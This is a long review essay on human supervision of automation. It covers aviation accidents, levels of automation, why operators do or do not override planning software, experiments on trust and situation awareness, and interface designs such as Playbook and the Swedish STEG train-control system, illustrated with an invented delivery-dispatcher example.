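One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected when their readings stopped agreeing. One of the pilots raised the nose until the wings lost lift, and the crew did not recover from this stall before the aircraft hit the sea a few minutes later. To begin recovering, a pilot had to push the control stick forward to lower the nose, but the crew first had to work out that the aircraft had stalled, at night and with some instruments giving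 false readings. Elish argued that public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although the automation had also shaped the situation they faced.

The pilots made serious errors, and Elish's idea does not settle how much blame they deserve. Official investigators also do not always look only at the operator's errors. In this case, the French investigators also recommended changes to training and cockpit equipment. If they had concluded only that the crew should have lowered the nose, their report would have given nobody a reason to make a stall easier to recognise.

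The decision not to account for the pilots' extra work came long before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. Hollnagel and Dekker report that Boeing insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no training to fly the new model. The MAX contained software meant to smooth out its differences from earlier versions for certification, but nobody told pilots or airlines that it existed before the first crash. When the software took over and pushed the nose down on that flight, the pilots had to diagnose a system they had never heard of.

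The 737 MAX also shows that the work can be left out for commercial reasons as well as through ignorance. Training costs airlines money, so an aircraft that pilots could fly without it was easier to sell. This gives a manufacturer an incentive not to look for extra work that pilots might have to do.

### The case for dividing up tasks

*Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, a review from Idaho National Laboratory, starts with two questions: whether full automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. If the answer to either is no, designers have to divide the tasks between people and machines. De Winter and Dodou write that theories about how people and machines complement each other are hard to test and give designers no explicit answer about whether to automate a particular function.

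They defend Fitts's list as a simple scientific theory of which functions organisations automate, not as a design manual. This defence is reasonable, but it does not answer most of Dekker and Woods's criticism, because a theory can correctly predict that a firm will automate its routing without helping with the work that follows.

Many designers use a finer tool called levels of automation. Each level describes how much control or authority a machine has over a task, from none to all, with various ways of sharing it in between. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports complaints that these scales are unscientific and treat people and machines as interchangeable. It also reports David Kaber and Mica Endsley's reply that the scales give a definite meaning to vague terms such as "semi-autonomous" and offer a systematic way to study how automation affects people. The levels can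 change while a system is running, and designers have to decide how much control to give the machine whether or not they use a scale.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, answered Kaber with experience from industry. They cited a 2013 report for the US aviation regulator, which found that several airlines' policies had at first ranked cockpit automation in fixed levels. Pilots use the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many combinations that do not form a single ranking. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

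At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker from the oil services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said they did. This is weak evidence that the levels aren't useful, and the standards body SAE has adopted levels for automated driving. The airlines' experience is more informative because they had tried to work with the levels and could not place their equipment on the scale. That problem is more basic than how levels affect performance, which researchers have studied in experiments.

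Levels also don't capture some differences in hidden work. Two planners that both act unless the operator objects are at the same level, but if one shows its reasons and preserves manual edits while the other does neither, their operators have very different jobs. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a 2019 review that treats the division of tasks as a comparison of the trade-offs between alternative arrangements. That approach could account for the difference if somebody lists the operator's work under each arrangement.

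### Supervision as a task in its own right

*Detecting Occurrences of the "Substitution Myth"* proposes putting this work into the models that engineers already use. In model-based systems engineering, a project describes a system in a shared formal model, which sets out the system's functions and which person or component performs each one. The paper objects that engineers can replace a person with a machine in such a model as if nothing else had to change. Somebody must then make sure the machine is working properly, so the paper offers a template that includes this supervision. Engineers can apply it to existing systems or use it to compare options for new ones. The examples are all military and cover systems for self-protection in electronic warfare and the command of sensors and weapons on land.

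Applied to the delivery firm, this approach would mean that moving "assign stops to vans" from the dispatcher to the planner also added new tasks to the model. They might look like this:

| New task for the dispatcher | What the engineers would have to specify |
| --- | --- |
| Check a doubtful route | Which data and reasons the dispatcher can see, and how long checking takes |
| Change the route | Who may change it, and how late |
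| Protect the change from the next run | How long the lock lasts, and who removes it |
| Tell the people affected | Which drivers and customers, and who contacts them |

If each task had a time beside it, the firm would see the four hours of daily work before buying the planner. It could then hire someone to do the work or ask the supplier to reduce it.

However, a template cannot supply the times. An engineer who has never watched a dispatcher might enter five seconds for changing a route and leave the other rows almost empty. No list of a job's tasks is ever complete, and the nurses' list suggests that managers who believe a model covers all the supervision may find it even harder to notice what is missing.

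Operators may also have reasons to keep some of their work out of the model. Nardi warns that visibility has drawbacks as well as benefits, and the telephone operators had already experienced one of the drawbacks. A manager who can see how many minutes a dispatcher spends checking routes can provide staff for that work, but can also limit the time allowed for it.

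## Is the cost of stepping in really what stops operators?

A dispatcher notices a doubtful route, looks at it for a moment and leaves it alone. The six minutes it would take to change the route may have deterred her. But she may instead have lost the skill of building routes by hand, lost track of where the vans are, or trusted the planner more than it deserves. The route may also be fine, in which case she was right to leave it.

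Someone watching her would see the same thing in each case, but the firm would need a different remedy. An easier editing screen won't help a dispatcher who hasn't noticed the problem, and practice at drawing up routes won't help one who is too busy. The railway, life-support and cloud computing cases show that the hidden work exists, but it is harder to show that it changes what operators decide.

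### A rule for stepping in

A simple rule, offered here as an illustration, shows how the cost of intervening could matter. Let p be the chance that the plan is wrong, G the loss the operator avoids by correcting a wrong plan, H the harm of overriding a good one, and C the work of intervening. On average, stepping in gains pG and loses (1 − p)H, and the operator pays C either way. It is therefore worthwhile when pG − (1 − p)H − C is above zero, which is the same as:

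p > (H + C) / (G + H)

Suppose that correcting a wrong route saves 60 minutes of delay, changing a good one adds 20, and the dispatcher thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that this route is wrong. She knows that an override takes about 6 minutes of her time, but the designer of the screen assumes it takes none. If a minute of her time is worth as much as a minute of delay, her threshold is 26/80, or 0.325, so she rightly holds back. The designer expects her to act, because with C at zero the threshold is 20/80, or 0.25. An override would lose 2 minutes on average, whereas the designer expected it to save 4.

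The designer might well call her complacent, though the two of them agree about everything except C.

However, under this rule she decides before looking into the problem. In the two-van example, the dispatcher spent 2.5 of her 6 minutes finding out why the planner had chosen van A and whether van B could take the stop. If those 2.5 minutes settled whether the plan was wrong, she would spend the other 3.5 only when it was. She would then gain 0.3 × (60 − 3.5) − 2.5, or about 14 minutes on average, so she should investigate. When stepping in takes only a few minutes, that time is a good reason to do nothing only if checking is inconclusive or the deadline comes first.

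The other explanations change different parts of the rule:

| Why the operator leaves a plan alone | What it changes |
| --- | --- |
| Stepping in takes too much work | C is high |
| She has lost the skill | G is smaller and H larger, because her own plan would be worse |
| She has lost track of the situation | Her estimate of p is unreliable, and C is higher because she has to catch up |
| She trusts the planner too much | Her estimate of p is too low |
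| The planner is usually right | p really is low |

The explanations overlap, especially in the third row. An operator who has lost track of the situation has more work to do before she can step in, so evidence of poor awareness can also be evidence of hidden work.

### Why a sensible operator may leave an aid unused

The effort of dealing with automation can also stop people from switching it on. In a 1991 report for NASA, *Acquisition and Production of Skilled Behavior in Dynamic Decision-Making Tasks*, Kirlik set out to model why an "aid" can, and should, go unused. The journal version, *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction*, followed in 1993. It deals with aids that take over a task from the operator, such as an autopilot. These remove some work but add other work, because somebody has to program, engage and disengage them. That added work can outweigh the benefit,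 depending on how the aid is designed and what else the operator has to do.

Suppose an autopilot saves a pilot 10 seconds of attention per minute but takes 40 seconds to program and 10 to disengage. It has to run for five minutes before it saves any attention overall, so a pilot who expects to change course every three minutes should fly by hand. An observer who overlooked the time spent programming and disengaging the autopilot might attribute that choice to distrust and send the pilot for training on how reliable it is.

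Kirlik's argument is about handing work to a machine, but it also applies to taking work back. If switching takes effort in both directions, a sensible operator will often stay with the current arrangement. The same dispatcher might keep planning routes by hand on a day that began that way, and leave the planner running on a day that began with it on. We could infer little about her opinion of the planner from either choice.

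The argument shows that inaction can be reasonable, but not that reluctant operators have actually weighed the effort of stepping in. Some evidence suggests that effort isn't what deters them. Sinaiko found in 1972 that people overrode a computer more often when they were busy, which is when the extra work should have deterred them most. They may have had more at stake at those times, or the computer may have performed badly under heavy loads.

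### Overriding as signal detection

In 1985, Woods proposed separating some of these explanations by using signal detection theory to model the person who filters a machine's solutions. The theory describes how people make yes-or-no decisions from uncertain evidence, such as whether a mark on a radar screen is an aircraft. It distinguishes between the person's sensitivity and their response criterion. Sensitivity is how well they can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The response criterion is how much evidence they need before accepting or rejecting a solution, given the benefits and drawbacks of the possible outcomes. The work of intervening is one of those drawbacks, so it should affect the criterion.

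In this invented example, two dispatchers each review 100 plans, of which 20 are bad. In the standard version of the theory, they have the same sensitivity and differ only in how much evidence they need before they override a plan. As before, G is 60 minutes and H is 20.

| | Strict dispatcher | Lenient dispatcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad plans overridden, out of 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Good plans overridden, out of 80 | 8 | 40 |
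| Net saving if an override takes no work | 440 minutes | 280 minutes |
| Net saving if each override takes 6 minutes | 332 minutes | −68 minutes |

The lenient dispatcher overrides 58 plans to catch nearly all the bad ones. A manager who counted only the bad plans caught would prefer her, but once each override takes at least 6 minutes, the firm would be better off if she accepted every plan.

If the work involved deters operators, making overrides harder should reduce overrides of both good and bad plans, as in the strict dispatcher's column. An operator with poor awareness, by contrast, can't tell good plans from bad, so she will miss more of the bad ones for any given number of good ones she overrides. The method does not distinguish the effect of the work of overriding from misplaced trust, because an operator who overrates the planner also needs more evidence before rejecting a plan.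 It also requires knowing which plans were bad, which a firm's override log does not record.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied the theory to a person and a machine working in sequence. An automated monitor alerts the operator to a possible problem, and the operator combines the alert with other evidence and decides what to do. According to Woods's summary, the pair could do much better or much worse than the machine alone, depending mainly on the machine's criterion and on the person's workload and way of monitoring.

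A sensitive machine can therefore still give poor advice. The analysis found that an alert quickly lost value as evidence if the machine was biased towards or against reporting a problem. A planner that flags every slightly doubtful route will catch all the bad ones, but if nine flags in ten are false and each takes two minutes to check, the dispatcher spends 20 minutes checking for every real problem. If she starts to ignore the flags, it is partly because of the threshold the designer chose.

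### Taking over after a failure

Poor situation awareness is the best-studied rival explanation. Researchers have mostly tested it by letting automation run for a while, making it fail and measuring how well people take over. In some of the earliest experiments, around 1980, Wickens and Kessel found that people detected a system's failures better when they had been controlling it by hand than when they had been monitoring automation.

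The National Academies cite a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris as a source for the link with awareness. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, gave students different amounts of control over the decisions, and then had the expert system fail. Low situation awareness went together with slower decisions after the failure. Both got worse as the automation did more, with a rank correlation of −0.84 in each case. (On this scale, −1 would mean that every step up in automation made things worse, and 0 would mean no consistent direction.)

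The hidden-work argument also predicts slow decisions. Students who had been following the expert system had to work out the current situation before they could choose a route, and that took time. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people have to catch up before they can take over. It provides little evidence about the decay of skill that Bainbridge described, because students who have only just learned a task have no long-practised skill to lose. It also doesn't show what makes people decide to step in, because the expert system had stopped working and the students had to carry on without it.

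Later experiments gave mixed results. A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 of them, each of which compared at least two "degrees of automation". The degree is higher when the automation has more authority over a task or takes on a later stage of the work. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

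| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better performance when the automation worked normally and worse performance after it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that this pattern is called the "lumberjack effect" after the saying that the higher trees are, the harder they fall. The workload result just missed statistical significance.

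These figures measure how consistent the direction of the effects was, not how large they were. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and counted statistically insignificant differences as ties. A correlation of −0.34 could therefore come from delays of half a second or half a minute.

The meta-analysis also reported that the trouble was worst when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, as a route planner does. In the six experiments that covered this shift, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but this figure is uncertain because only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. The finding still has a plausible explanation, since people who choose actions themselves probably remember more of the situation.

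A larger difficulty in applying these results to planners is that "breakdown" here meant the automation stopped completely and people had to do its job by hand. A planner that produces a bad route is still running, and the dispatcher has to decide whether to interfere. The experiments show that people often take over badly when they have no choice, but they don't explain why people hold back when intervening is optional.

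### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Results from students in a laboratory may also not apply to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found that the degree of automation had no effect.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) then reported an experiment with licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight three-person crews each worked through four scenarios, and a computer carried out a different share of the written procedures in each. In every scenario, a relief valve, which lets out excess pressure, stuck open. The crew first met the fault during a routine test lasting about half an hour. A second disturbance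 and then an automatic reactor shutdown made it recur, and each time the crew was supposed to close a second valve to stop the loss of coolant.

The lumberjack effect predicts that crews with more automation will be less aware of the situation and handle the stuck valve worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found that awareness rose with automation, and found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the fault.

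Wickens and colleagues gave five reasons why this was not a proper test:

- The valve failed, while the automation itself kept working.
- The awareness measure asked which plant readings were important, not what the readings were.
- The operators' own ratings of being out of the loop did get worse with more automation.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between good days and bad ones.

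The criticism of the awareness measure is strong, so the reported rise in awareness is weak evidence. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews also gave their ratings after the scenario had ended, by which time they might have worked out what had happened.

The objection about the valve is less convincing for planning software. Such software does sometimes break down completely, as at AWS, but more often it keeps working while circumstances change, as when a loading bay closes or a train gets stuck. The nuclear experiment is closer to this situation than an experiment in which the automation disappears would be.

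Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objection about the number of crews in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and stood by their conclusions. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, which gave them a much better chance of detecting an effect, and again found no effect on response time or performance. This makes a large effect unlikely in this simulator but doesn't rule one out elsewhere, because the crews met a stuck valve in every scenario and could hardly have been surprised by it after the first.

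Even so, the crews found the task hard. Some discovered that they could close the second valve, others tried less productive approaches, and some never solved the problem. Closing a valve is simple, and most of the difficulty lay in working out that it was the right thing to do. The published comparisons don't separate the time crews spent working this out from the time they spent acting, although a simulator's record of every command could probably be used to separate them.

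Kaber, who defends levels of automation, conceded that individual experiments disagree. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he still considers the levels useful and the best guide researchers can offer designers, but wants more detailed models that predict better. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that 65 years of imprecise predictions were reason enough to consider dropping the idea. Endsley has continued to defend the general pattern. In a 2017 statement that the National Academies quote as the "automation conundrum", she argued that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely the people overseeing it are to know what they need to when they have to take over.

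Defenders of the lumberjack effect can also point to accidents involving experienced crews. Of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents Gawron documented in 2019, 58 per cent involved people who were out of the loop or had lost awareness of the situation. In 36 per cent, people had trouble interacting with the automation, such as when directing it under time pressure. Some cases involved both. Both problems therefore occur outside the laboratory, but we can't tell from these cases how common either is, because the list leaves out all the flights on which a crew stepped in successfully.

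Poor awareness is thus a credible alternative explanation, but it is unclear how widely it applies. The laboratory evidence for it is fairly consistent but comes mostly from students. The best-known experiment with professionals found no harm, though it had too few crews to be conclusive.

### Too much trust, or too little

Operators who trust a planner too much will leave bad plans alone even if changing them is easy. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes "misuse" of an aid, which is relying on it too much, from "disuse", which is relying on it too little. The framework predicts that whether people use the aid depends partly on how its reliability compares with that of doing the job by hand. It also allows for social and motivational influences.

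The comparison matters because a planner can make mistakes and still be worth relying on. If it gets one route in ten wrong and a dispatcher working by hand gets two in ten wrong, she should usually leave its routes alone. Her trust is misplaced only if she has misjudged one of those error rates. Otherwise, retraining her to be more suspicious would make the firm's deliveries worse.

Two earlier cases suggest that effort alone does not explain why operators fail to step in. The British signallers who intervened most tended to trust automatic route setting least, although everyone at a workstation had the same controls. In the flight-planning experiment, some pilots kept a poor suggested route although rejecting it took only a few clicks. They had misjudged the risk, so a quicker way of entering a route would not have helped.

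Trust and the effort of stepping in can also reinforce each other. A dispatcher who finds checking laborious will check less, and so see fewer of the planner's mistakes. After a few months she may come to believe that it makes hardly any. She would then report high trust on a questionnaire, and a researcher might conclude that she rarely stepped in because she trusted the planner, when her trust had grown out of the effort of checking.

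### Do overrides make things better?

The hidden-work argument supports the conclusion often drawn from it, that operators should step in more, only if the overrides they don't make would have been good ones.

*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, 2013) gives a theoretical reason for doubt. A person working with a fallible aid can easily do worse than the same person working alone, even if the aid is much more accurate than the person. Suppose a dispatcher working alone gets 70 routes in 100 right and the planner gets 85. If she accepts all 15 of the planner's bad routes and replaces 20 of its good ones with bad ones of her own, together they get 65 right. They would get 70 right if she ignored the planner and 85 if she never overrode it. Lehner concludes that using a decision aid as an aid is counterproductive unless certain conditions hold.

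Evidence from real companies is mixed. In a 2009 study, Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where staff could adjust forecasts made by software. In three of the companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Staff also did better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it, which suggests they were too optimistic about sales.

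The difference in size probably arises because people make large changes when they know something specific, such as that a big customer has cancelled. Many small changes may be little more than tinkering. If so, requiring a little effort could help, because people are less likely to tinker when each change takes five minutes. Under the decision rule, a small C discourages overrides that were hardly worth making.

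But effort is a crude filter, because the work a change takes has little to do with how much good it would do. Moving a stop from one van to another takes a lot of work because other deliveries depend on it, even when the dispatcher has a good reason.

Overrides did worse in a field experiment that Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha published in 2020. A car-parts retailer used software to decide which products its stores should stock, and its merchants could override the decisions. Their overrides reduced profit by nearly 6 per cent overall. Making overrides easier might have cost the retailer money, unless the easier tools also helped the merchants judge better.

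Forecasts and stock decisions are easier to change than a plan whose parts depend on one another, so these results may not apply to routes or train paths. They also cover only the overrides people made. A dispatcher who knew that a loading bay was closing but gave up on changing the plan because of the work involved would leave no record in such data. Field studies of this kind can therefore show whether the typical override helps, but not whether the abandoned ones would have helped.

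### An experiment on cost alone

To isolate C, a researcher would have to change the work of intervening and leave everything else the same. This is hard because many ways of reducing the work also change what the operator knows. For example, a display that explains the reasons for a plan saves her time, but it also helps her judge whether the plan is wrong. If she then stepped in more often, the researcher could not tell which effect was responsible.

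The cleanest approach is to vary only the work after the decision. Experienced dispatchers could review the same routes on the same screen in two conditions. In one, the software would lock each edit and notify the drivers automatically. In the other, the dispatcher would have to do both by hand, as in the example with two vans. The planner, faults, information and stakes would stay the same. Each dispatcher would work in both conditions, in random order, so differences in skill and general trust would cancel out.

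Some of the routes would have to be good, so that the researcher could measure sensitivity as well as the criterion. For a random half of the routes, dispatchers would also estimate how likely the plan was to be wrong. Being asked might make them unusually suspicious, and comparing the two halves would show whether it did.

If the effort of stepping in matters, dispatchers who give a route a 30 per cent chance of being wrong should change it more often when the follow-up work is automatic than when they must do it by hand. With the numbers used earlier, they should change it only when the work is automatic. If they leave just as many routes alone in both conditions, skill, awareness, trust or the quality of the planner must explain most of their inaction.

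The experiment would need far more decisions than most simulator studies collect. If the decisions were independent, it would need about 385 on doubtful routes in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the intervention rate from 50 to 40 per cent. Twenty dispatchers could make that many by each reviewing 20 doubtful routes per condition. The number needed would differ somewhat in practice, because one person's decisions tend to resemble one another.

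Even this design would measure only part of the hidden work, because it leaves out the effort of noticing a problem and understanding the plan. That effort cannot be varied without also changing what the operator knows. A researcher could study some of it by letting dispatchers choose whether to open an explanation and changing only how long it took to appear. If a 30-second wait led many of them to accept the route without reading the explanation, the effort of understanding the plan would be deterring them before they had formed a view about whether to step in.

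## Can automation be designed so that stepping in takes less work?

In the two-van example, dragging the stop was the quickest part of the job, so making it easier would hardly have helped the dispatcher. Researchers have proposed several designs that would shorten the rest of her work, from finding out the planner's reasons to telling the driver, but most of these designs also give the operator something new to do.

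### Seeing what the machine will do, and changing it

*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) argues that designers need to build in observability and directability from the beginning. Observable software shows what it is doing and what it will do next, in relation to the state of the process. A list of van A's next ten stops shows the plan, but a dispatcher also needs to see that the van is running 20 minutes late and will miss the seventh delivery window. Users also need to be able to redirect the software fluently. A planner that lets the dispatcher cancel a whole route but not change one stop is hard to direct, because she has to replan nine good stops to fix a bad one.

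Being able to see what automation will do and being able to control it are each much less useful without the other. British signallers, for instance, could hold back automatic route setting (ARS) but could not see what it was about to do.

Christoffersen and Woods also argued that many systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that don't communicate or cooperate. If so, a firm may not find out how poorly its planning software communicates until its experienced dispatchers leave.

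*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) compares working with a machine to working in a team. Teammates signal what they are doing, check on each other's progress and try to be predictable. This takes time and energy, which the paper calls coordination costs. The tenth challenge is for every team member, including the machine, to help keep these costs down.

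In one of their examples, from an Army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander could not tell whether one staff member had noticed it, so he called to make sure. The display saved him from having to pass on the news, but he still had to check that the staff member had seen it. A dispatcher who changes a route on a driver's screen has the same problem and will probably phone the driver.

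Klein and colleagues thought good interface design was only part of the answer, because people also need to be able to anticipate what the software will do. They noted that making software more adaptable can make it less predictable. Suppose planning software learns that a dispatcher always moves harbour stops to van B and starts doing it for her. This saves her a few edits, but when she later moves a stop herself, she may not be able to tell whether the software has already allowed for the change.

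They were more hopeful about "policies", which are limits on the software's behaviour that people can change while it runs. A rule that no van may enter the harbour after three o'clock applies to every later planning run, so the dispatcher does not have to lock each harbour stop separately. But somebody has to remember to remove the rule when the harbour reopens.

### Filling in an interdependence table

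A designer told to make a planner observable still has to decide which of its thousands of data items to display. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) complained that levels of automation gave designers no help with such questions. They considered a computer that fetches a list of options, waits for a person to ask it to choose one, and then gives that person time to approve or stop its choice. If the computer no longer waits to be asked, it becomes a little more autonomous, but the person loses a chance to direct it and can no longer see the options it rejected. A table of what each party needs from the other shows both losses, which a level number hides.

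The same group developed this idea into a method and, in *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), used it to build a control system for a humanoid robot. Designers break a task into small parts and list the abilities each part requires. For each arrangement they want to consider, they name one performer and any possible helpers. They rate whether the performer can do the part reliably, unreliably, only with help or not at all. They also rate whether each helper is essential, would make the work more reliable or more efficient, or has nothing to contribute.

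Wherever help is possible, the designers ask what the helper must see, what each party must be able to predict, and how the help will change what the performer does. For example, a robot might be able to steer around obstacles but be unreliable at judging whether it can drive over one. A person can judge this better, so the person has to see the obstacle, the robot has to ask before it continues, and the answer has to affect its route. In a 2001 project by Terrence Fong, the robot sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a handheld computer.

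The humanoid robot competed in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Teams remotely operated a simulated robot that had to cross rough ground, drive a vehicle and connect a hose. For picking up the hose, the main entries in the table come to this:

| Part of the task | Robot | Remote operator | What the design had to provide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognise the hose | Cannot | Can | A way to tell the robot where the hose is |
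| Keep its balance while walking | Has to do it alone | Can contribute little | Reliable walking software |
| Position the hand | Can, but not reliably | Can, but not reliably | Both options, with a preview of the arm's position |
| Check the grip | Cannot | Can | A view from any angle, and a chance to stop |

To deal with the first row, the team gave the operator a virtual hose to drag into place over the real one in the video. The robot then used the virtual hose's position to plan where to walk. When the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose slid away from the real one, so the operator could see the error and drag the virtual hose back into place.

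The row about the grip explained why replaying a script had failed. The team had recorded a successful attempt at grasping and lifting the hose for the robot to replay. But the robot could not check its own grip, and the script gave the operator no chance to check it. After many failed attempts, the team let the operator play the script one step at a time and preview each movement. A poor movement still meant abandoning the script and recording another, so the team finally let the operator change, repeat or skip any step.

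In the contest's five hose runs, the operator used an average of 10 scripts per run, paused them nine times to check progress and made seven corrections. Half the scripts ran without intervention. Eight of the 50 failed, and the team recovered each time. It won the contest with 52 of a possible 60 points, against 39 for the runner-up.

The victory is weak evidence for the method, because the teams differed in many other ways, including how well their robots walked. The account of the script is more useful, because the team, the robot and the task stayed the same while the design changed. However, Johnson and colleagues do not report failure rates for the earlier versions or how long each correction took. The figures suggest that the design made stepping in practical, and that the operator then did it often.

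The team also kept a control for setting the robot's joints directly, which the operator used for only 1 per cent of arm commands. For the other 99 per cent, the operator dragged a virtual arm on the screen. Without the joint control, the team would have failed three of the five hose runs. A designer who relied on a usage log might have removed that control to simplify the screen.

For the van planner, this kind of table would include a row for knowing when a loading bay closes, which would have shown the designers that the dispatcher needed a field for closing times. But the method depends on somebody thinking of the row. It also takes repeated effort, because each form of help can create a new need. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a blind person's guide dog, which finds a way but has to be told where to go.

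### Calling a play

The contest team's scripts resemble an older idea from the control of unmanned vehicles, in which the operator gives orders the way a coach calls a play. The players already know the play, so the coach does not have to tell each of them where to run. In the "Playbook" interface that Miller (2002) described, a play sets a goal and a range of acceptable behaviour for each vehicle. Planning software works out the details, but the operator can restrict how it carries out the play.

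A delivery planner with such an interface could accept several kinds of instruction:

- A goal, such as delivering everything in the harbour by three.
- Part of a plan, such as giving the harbour to van B and letting the software arrange the other vans.
- A prohibition, such as not using van 4.
- A requirement, such as taking the ring road.
- A priority, such as putting punctuality ahead of fuel.

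Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argued that this works only if the person and the software share a model of how large tasks divide into smaller ones. The dispatcher can then give an order for the whole harbour or for a single stop, and the planner can fit it into the right place. Miller and Parasuraman called such automation "adaptable" because the person decides how much to delegate, whereas the machine decides in "adaptive" automation.

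Delegating more to automation reduces an operator's workload but makes the result less predictable. A dispatcher who specifies every stop knows what will happen but has done the planning herself. If she asks only for punctual deliveries, she has little to do until she needs to understand the software's plan. The trade-off remains with the Playbook, but she can choose a different balance for each task. She might specify the harbour route closely because she knows about the loading bay, and let the software plan the suburban routes.

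British signallers left coarse contingency plans unused. A play they could adjust, for example by exempting two trains, might have been more useful, but they would still have needed time to find the right play during an incident.

*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005), the best-known test of the Playbook idea, reports three experiments with a simulated game in which a person directed up to eight robots to capture an opponent's flag. Players could call automated plays, steer the robots by hand from point to point, or do both. In one experiment, they performed best when they could do both, although they rated their workload slightly higher. In another, flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots but not with eight.

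The result with eight robots is the most relevant to automated planning, because one person often supervises dozens of vehicles. An operator with more ways to give orders must also choose among them, and may be too busy to benefit from them. The game was also simpler than a delivery plan. A player could see a poor play going wrong and call another, but a dispatcher may not see the effects of a poor instruction for hours.

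### Editing the plan that trains will follow

Swedish railway researchers proposed a more radical change than either of these designs, which they called control by re-planning. Traffic controllers, who do the same job as British signallers, would spend their time revising the traffic plan, and automation would carry out the current version.

In *Train Traffic Control By Re-planning In Real-time*, Wikström, Kauppi and colleagues (2004) started from how hard controllers already worked to understand the traffic. They found that controllers had to use long experience to combine fragments from many separate information systems into a mental picture of the traffic. This took so much effort that controllers were still gathering information when they should have been solving problems.

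Sandblad, Andersson and colleagues (2010) describe STEG, the system that came out of this research, in *Development And Implementation Of New Principles And Systems For Train Traffic Control*. STEG displays the traffic plan as a graph of time against distance, with a line for each train. The controller changes the plan by moving a train's line or giving the train a different track. The software calculates and shows the effects on all the trains in that part of the graph, and helps the controller find conflicts. The automation sets the routes as each part of the plan comes due.

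In an invented example, an eastbound train leaves station A at 10:00 and reaches station B at 10:12. A westbound train is due to leave B for A at 10:05 on the same single track. The trains' lines on the graph cross between the stations, so the controller can see the conflict without arithmetic. She moves the westbound train's departure to 10:13. Its line shifts to show it arriving eight minutes later at each following station, except where the timetable has slack, and she can immediately see whether it crosses another train's line farther on.

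The graph shows the controller the planned movements and their conflicts in one place, and the software works out the knock-on effects of a change before she commits to it. She also doesn't need to lock the change, because STEG's automation follows her plan and, unlike ARS, has no plan of its own to restore.

In return, the controller must do more of the planning, including deciding which train goes first at a junction. This adds work on a quiet day. But a controller who has been revising the plan all morning already has much of what Bainbridge called working storage, so she has less to catch up on when something goes wrong.

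The researchers first tried the idea in a simulator with 21 controllers. Most of them liked it, but train traffic is so complex that the researchers could answer some questions only by testing on a working railway. That test began in April 2008 at the control centre in Norrköping, on part of the main line between Stockholm and southern Sweden. According to *STEG*, the project's web page at Uppsala University, the team made changes after a first evaluation in May, started a new test period in September and evaluated the system again at the end of the year. The evaluation used observations, interviews, questionnaires, video recordings, controllers' diaries and logs.

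*Operative tests of a new system for train traffic control* (Isaksson-Lutteman, Kauppi and colleagues, 2009) concluded, after STEG had been used to control real trains for six months, that it supported the work efficiently and that controllers accepted it well. *The GMOC Model*, a thesis that used STEG as its test case, reports that the better display took up less of controllers' mental capacity and led to more precise plans. A later version, MULTI-STEG, let several controllers share plans that each had previously kept in their heads. *Future Train Traffic Control* reports that attitudes towards it were positive, despite some mistakes in how the railway introduced it.

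Six months with real trains is better evidence than a short simulation, but the people who designed STEG also evaluated it. The Norrköping controllers felt they had taken an active part in the design, so they may have been unusually favourable towards it. Their satisfaction is also not a measure of how many minutes an intervention took before and after. The experiment with British signallers, by contrast, compared workload and delays on the same half hour of traffic.

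The graph alone did little to help operators tell other people when the plan changed. A train driver who does not know about a change may hurry towards a red signal. Sandblad later proposed that everyone should work from one continuously updated plan, and that drivers should get advice on how to follow it. *The GMOC Model* reports indications that such advice reduces the need to re-plan, presumably because trains keep closer to the plan.

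### The collision near Piteå

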